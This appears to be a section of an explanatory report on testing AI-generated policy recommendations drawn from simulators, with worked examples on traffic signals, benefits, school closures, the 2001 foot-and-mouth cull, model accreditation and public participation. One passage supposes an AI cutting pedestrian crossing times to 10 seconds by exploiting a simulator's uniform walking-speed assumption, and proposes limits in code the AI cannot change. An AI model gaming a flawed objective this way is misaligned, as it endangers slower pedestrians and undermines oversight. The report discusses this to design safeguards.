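| What the model must predict | Traffic in a month it has not seen | The effect of an earlier benefit change | The effects of school holidays and past closures |
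| Assumptions to vary | Traffic volume and driver behaviour | How each group responds to better pay | What children and parents do during a closure |
| Score in a second simulator | Optional | Required | Required, with different assumptions |

The AI predicts that its traffic signal timings will cut delays by 12%. An unsafe timing should stop the plan. If every simulated pedestrian walks at 1.2 metres a second, 10 seconds is enough to cross a 12-metre road, and the AI may cut the crossing time to 10 seconds to keep cars moving. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs 15 seconds. The city should set minimum crossing times in separate code that the AI can't change, much as engineers did for the speed limits in Tennessee.

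The city can then run the new timings on live data without connecting them to the signals. If nothing goes wrong, it can draw lots to decide which 20 weekdays use the old timings and which 20 use the new ones. If delays vary by about 10% from day to day, chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by about 3%, so a 12% improvement would be easy to see. Staff should monitor near misses and pedestrians' waiting times as well as delays to cars, and the signals should return to the old timings if a queue blocks a junction for more than ten minutes. An improvement of 7% would show that the simulator overestimated the benefit, but the city could still keep the new timings.

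**The benefit change.** In the region, 40,000 people receive a basic payment of €700 a month. Of these, 8,000 have part-time jobs that pay €500 a month, and they lose 80 cents of benefit for each euro they earn. The AI recommends reducing this to 50 cents and cutting the basic payment to €670. If nobody changes their behaviour, the government spends the same as before, the 8,000 with jobs gain €120 a month each, and the other 32,000 lose €30. The simulator predicts that another 2,400 people will take jobs because they would keep more of their pay. If few people do, the region will have taken money from people without work, including some who are too ill to work, with little increase in employment.

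The region should stop if the simulator can't predict what an earlier benefit change did, or if the extra jobs disappear in the second simulator. Otherwise it can test the better reward for working without the €30 cut. It could choose 3,000 people at random to keep the full €700 and lose only 50 cents of it per euro earned, and compare them with 3,000 others. If nobody changes how much they work, this costs €90,000 a month. The simulator predicts that the share of people in work will rise by 6 percentage points, and the trial would measure the rise to within about 2 points. If the region thinks only a rise of at least 3 points would justify the cut, it should decide beforehand to go ahead only if the trial measures a rise of at least 5.

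Even a good result could be misleading, because the 3,000 might take jobs that other people would have had. The region should therefore introduce the full change one district at a time, exempt people who can't work, and monitor employment and unpaid rent. It should restore the old payment if unpaid rent passes a limit set in advance.

Suppose the AI recommends closing every school for eight weeks during an epidemic. The government should reject the plan if the closure would do more harm than good under some plausible assumption. For example, patients might need 10,000 hospital beds at the peak when the country has staff for 8,000. Closing schools lowers the need to 9,000. But if 15% of hospital staff have to stay at home with their children, there are staff for only 6,800 beds, and the shortage grows from 2,000 beds to 2,200. A simulator with no link between schools and hospital staffing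 would not show this effect. The government could keep schools open for the children of hospital staff, but it would then have to test that version of the plan.

A trial before closing schools nationally may take too long. If infections double every five days, a two-week trial means starting the national closure with about seven times as many infections. The government could instead close schools at once, under an order that expires after three weeks unless ministers renew it. From the first day, it should track hospital admissions, staff absences and how many people children meet. If children replace most of their lost contacts elsewhere, schools should reopen early. Regions can reopen their schools in random order, which would provide the comparison that the government had no time to make at the start.

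### Does a high bar protect the status quo?

People who want governments to use AI can fairly object that nobody tests the alternatives this way. If only AI recommendations have to be tested, bad policies can last for decades. A city's signal timings may be fifteen years old, and ministers often set benefits without a trial. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked with a university's emergency planners, who usually started from the previous year's plan and improved it using their own judgement.

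Suppose a health measure has a 60% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 40% chance of causing 50 deaths a year. An official who insists on 95% confidence will reject it, although on average it would save 40 lives a year. The table compares the average number of lives saved by different approaches, ignoring the few lives affected by a small trial.

| | Measure could last ten years | Measure is useful for only one year |
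|---|---|---|
| Reject it | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt it and never learn whether it works | 400 | 40 |
| Test it for a year, then adopt it only if it works | 540 | 0 |
| Adopt it everywhere, and drop it after a year if it fails | 580 | 40 |

For a long-lasting measure, a trial is far better than adopting it blindly. In an emergency, requiring a trial can cause more deaths than it prevents. Adopting the measure everywhere and watching for failure would be the best option if the government could detect failure, saving 580 lives on average. But with everyone under the new measure, there is no comparison group, so the government may never learn that the measure has failed. In that case, this approach saves 400 lives on average.

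There are also good reasons to require more evidence for an AI's recommendation than for an official's. A search through thousands of rules tends to pick one that does better in the simulator than it would in reality, so the 60% in this example may be too high. The old timings have at least run on real streets for years, so people have had time to find their faults.

Years of use show only that a city can live with its signal timings, which may still be poor. An old benefit rule may have harmed people whom officials seldom hear from, and officials facing a new virus have no established policy to fall back on. Officials should therefore also have to give evidence for keeping the current policy. If they have none, a small trial of the alternative is usually easy to justify.

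### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

In February 2001, vets in Britain found foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. The government banned the movement of livestock and slaughtered the animals on infected farms, but cases kept rising. In late March, on the advice of several modelling teams, it set a target of killing animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48, even if the neighbours' animals looked healthy. By the end of September, about 2,000 farms had been infected and more than six million animals were dead. One of the models simulated the spread of infection between individual farms, though not all of them were agent-based.

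Three of the modellers, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson, defended the policy later that year in *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies on the foot and mouth epidemic in Great Britain*. They concluded that the wider culling had been essential and that the epidemic would have been much smaller if the government had applied the most efficient measures rigorously from an earlier date.

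Many vets disagreed. *Use and Abuse of Mathematical Models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) objected that nobody had validated the models. *Destructive Tension* (Mansley and colleagues, 2011) argued that the movement ban and the slaughter on infected farms had brought the spread under control a week before the automatic cull of neighbouring farms began.

The timing casts serious doubt on the claim that the cull turned the epidemic around, but it does not show that the cull was useless. If each infected farm infects 0.9 others on average, the epidemic is already shrinking, but each current case still leads to nine more before the epidemic ends. At 0.7, each leads to only about 2.3. A cull that started after the peak could therefore have prevented most of the later cases. This does not show that it did, and nobody can observe the same spring without the cull to check.

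Later tests of the models did not settle the dispute either. *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley and colleagues, 2008) tested how well a model of this type predicted which farms would report infection. Its accuracy was between 5% and 15%, about the same as the agreement between two runs of the model, so chance explains most of the misses. Its predictions of which farms would be culled matched the real epidemic less well than two runs matched each other, because culling depended on people's decisions. The study supports the model's account of how the disease spread, but it does not directly test what would have happened without the cull.

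The government's decision to act quickly is easier to defend than its failure to plan how to learn from the results. In late April 2001 it relaxed the culling rule for some cattle on neighbouring farms. It could have chosen at random which districts relaxed the rule first, and inspected the spared animals every day. That would have risked some further infections, but it might have shown whether killing healthy animals on neighbouring farms was necessary. NASA recommends that reports to decision-makers include dissenting technical opinions. Following that advice in 2001 would have put the vets' objections in front of ministers alongside the models' results.

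### Accreditation before use

The people who built a model are a poor choice to decide whether it has passed. In *[In]Credible Models*, Belfrage and colleagues recommend *accreditation*, in which independent assessors decide whether an organisation may use a model for a stated purpose. They cite a review of agent-based models in policy-making since 2000 that found no mention of a public administration formally assessing a model before using it.

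Armed forces have much more experience with this. The US Coast Guard first decides whether a simulation suits the problem, then documents its intended use and sets the criteria it must meet. It then appoints an accreditor, whose plan a senior official or group must approve. The process ends with a written decision on how staff may use the model, including any limits. The Coast Guard also sets thresholds for later changes, and a change that exceeds them leads to a new accreditation. For an AI system, retraining the rule or switching to a new language model should count as such a change.

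Belfrage and colleagues propose a similar process for agent-based models. An accreditation unit lists the tests it wants and what would count as passing. The modellers then write a *verification and validation plan*, which includes those tests and any others they think necessary, and add each result as they get it. They also log every change to the plan, so the assessors can see which tests the modellers dropped, and when.

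In one hypothetical example, a city is deciding whether to close its schools during COVID-19. An epidemiologist, a sociologist and a modelling expert, none with close ties to the modellers, form the accreditation unit. They ask for sensitivity tests, a full list of assumptions and some evidence, logical or numerical, that the model agrees with the real world. The unit accredits the model on the understanding that it should help more than it misleads.

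That may be enough if the model is a minor part of the discussion. It would be far too little for a national closure that an AI found by searching a simulator, because the unit's list doesn't require the model to have predicted the effect of any real intervention. Belfrage and colleagues have not yet tried their process on a real decision. An accreditation unit could also become too cautious if it hears complaints when it accepts a bad model but not when it rejects a good one.

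### Who is simulated, and who answers for the result

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using language-model simulations of society in policy. One concerns marginalised groups, such as disabled people or immigrants. Historical data about these groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a model can fit the data well and still present the effects of discrimination as a fact about how people behave. Luo and colleagues would give a simulation of these groups no significant role unless the modellers have checked it against what the communities report, worked with them to produce the calibration data, and disclosed which differences between people it can't capture. Otherwise, the modellers should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently in the official record.

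Leaving a group out prevents a false claim about it, but the policy may still apply to its members. In the benefit example, a region without a reliable simulation of disabled claimants would have to exempt them from the policy or get evidence about them from the trial.

Luo and colleagues also want the people affected to take part from the start, when the modellers choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure. Before officials act, those people should get the results in plain language and a formal chance to challenge how officials interpret them.

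The remaining precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissioned it should not control the validation, and people harmed by the decision need a way to contest it. Without this record, the developer, the commissioning agency and the minister can each blame the others. The record matters more when an AI builds the model. In the Italian vaccination example, the record should show that Claude chose the vaccination rates and name the official who accepted them.

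These rules would matter even if the simulation were accurate, because validation can't determine how a government will use it. Luo and colleagues point out that a good simulation of how immigrants behave could help a government design better services or plan harsher deportations.

### Does participation make a model accurate?

Luo and colleagues treat any difference between a model's output and a community's own reports as a failure of the model, which assumes that those reports are always right. Li and colleagues' study with the university's emergency planners is a useful test of this assumption because it shows what the planners contributed and what they could not have known.

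Between May 2024 and August 2025, five planners helped develop a simulation with language-model agents. The first version simulated 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The planners doubted that it was useful because much of the real communication would happen in private channels, so nobody could check the simulation against it. The project moved on to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during the graduation ceremony, an annual event that anyone can watch.

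The planners were very good at noticing what the simulation left out. They asked about wheelchair users, volunteers and bottlenecks, and one pointed out that students would look for their families. Even so, they came to trust the simulation and used recordings from a version without families to train volunteers. When the researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of those present were family and friends, and the worst crowding was near their seats.

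The researchers then added families, bringing the total to about 13,000 agents. In June the planners judged that the simulated crowd left the stadium much as real crowds do, taking about 20 minutes. The test was weaker than it seems, because the researchers had redesigned the model after watching the ceremony. The planners still took the result as a reason to trust the model in storms and bomb threats. A routine exit can show whether the aisles are in the right places, but not what people do when frightened.

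In the severe weather simulation, 80% of people left in 23% less time when an extra exit was open, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The planners sent the extra exit for a feasibility review and adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether any of these changes makes people safer. A drill with and without the extra exit would be an inexpensive first test, though participants would not be fleeing a real threat such as a bomb.

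Participation provides some evidence about a model's accuracy. If people who know a place say that something is missing from the model, modellers should take it seriously and check. Their agreement that the model looks right is much weaker evidence, especially about an event none of them has seen. People can also be wrong about how they will behave, so their disagreement with the model is a reason to collect data, not proof that the model has failed.

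People who will live under a policy are also entitled to take part, whether or not their input makes the model more accurate. In the benefit example, claimants can say whether an extra 2,400 jobs would justify taking €30 a month from people who can't find work, which a trial can't settle. Even if they agreed, the region would still need the trial to find out whether the simulator was right about the jobs.
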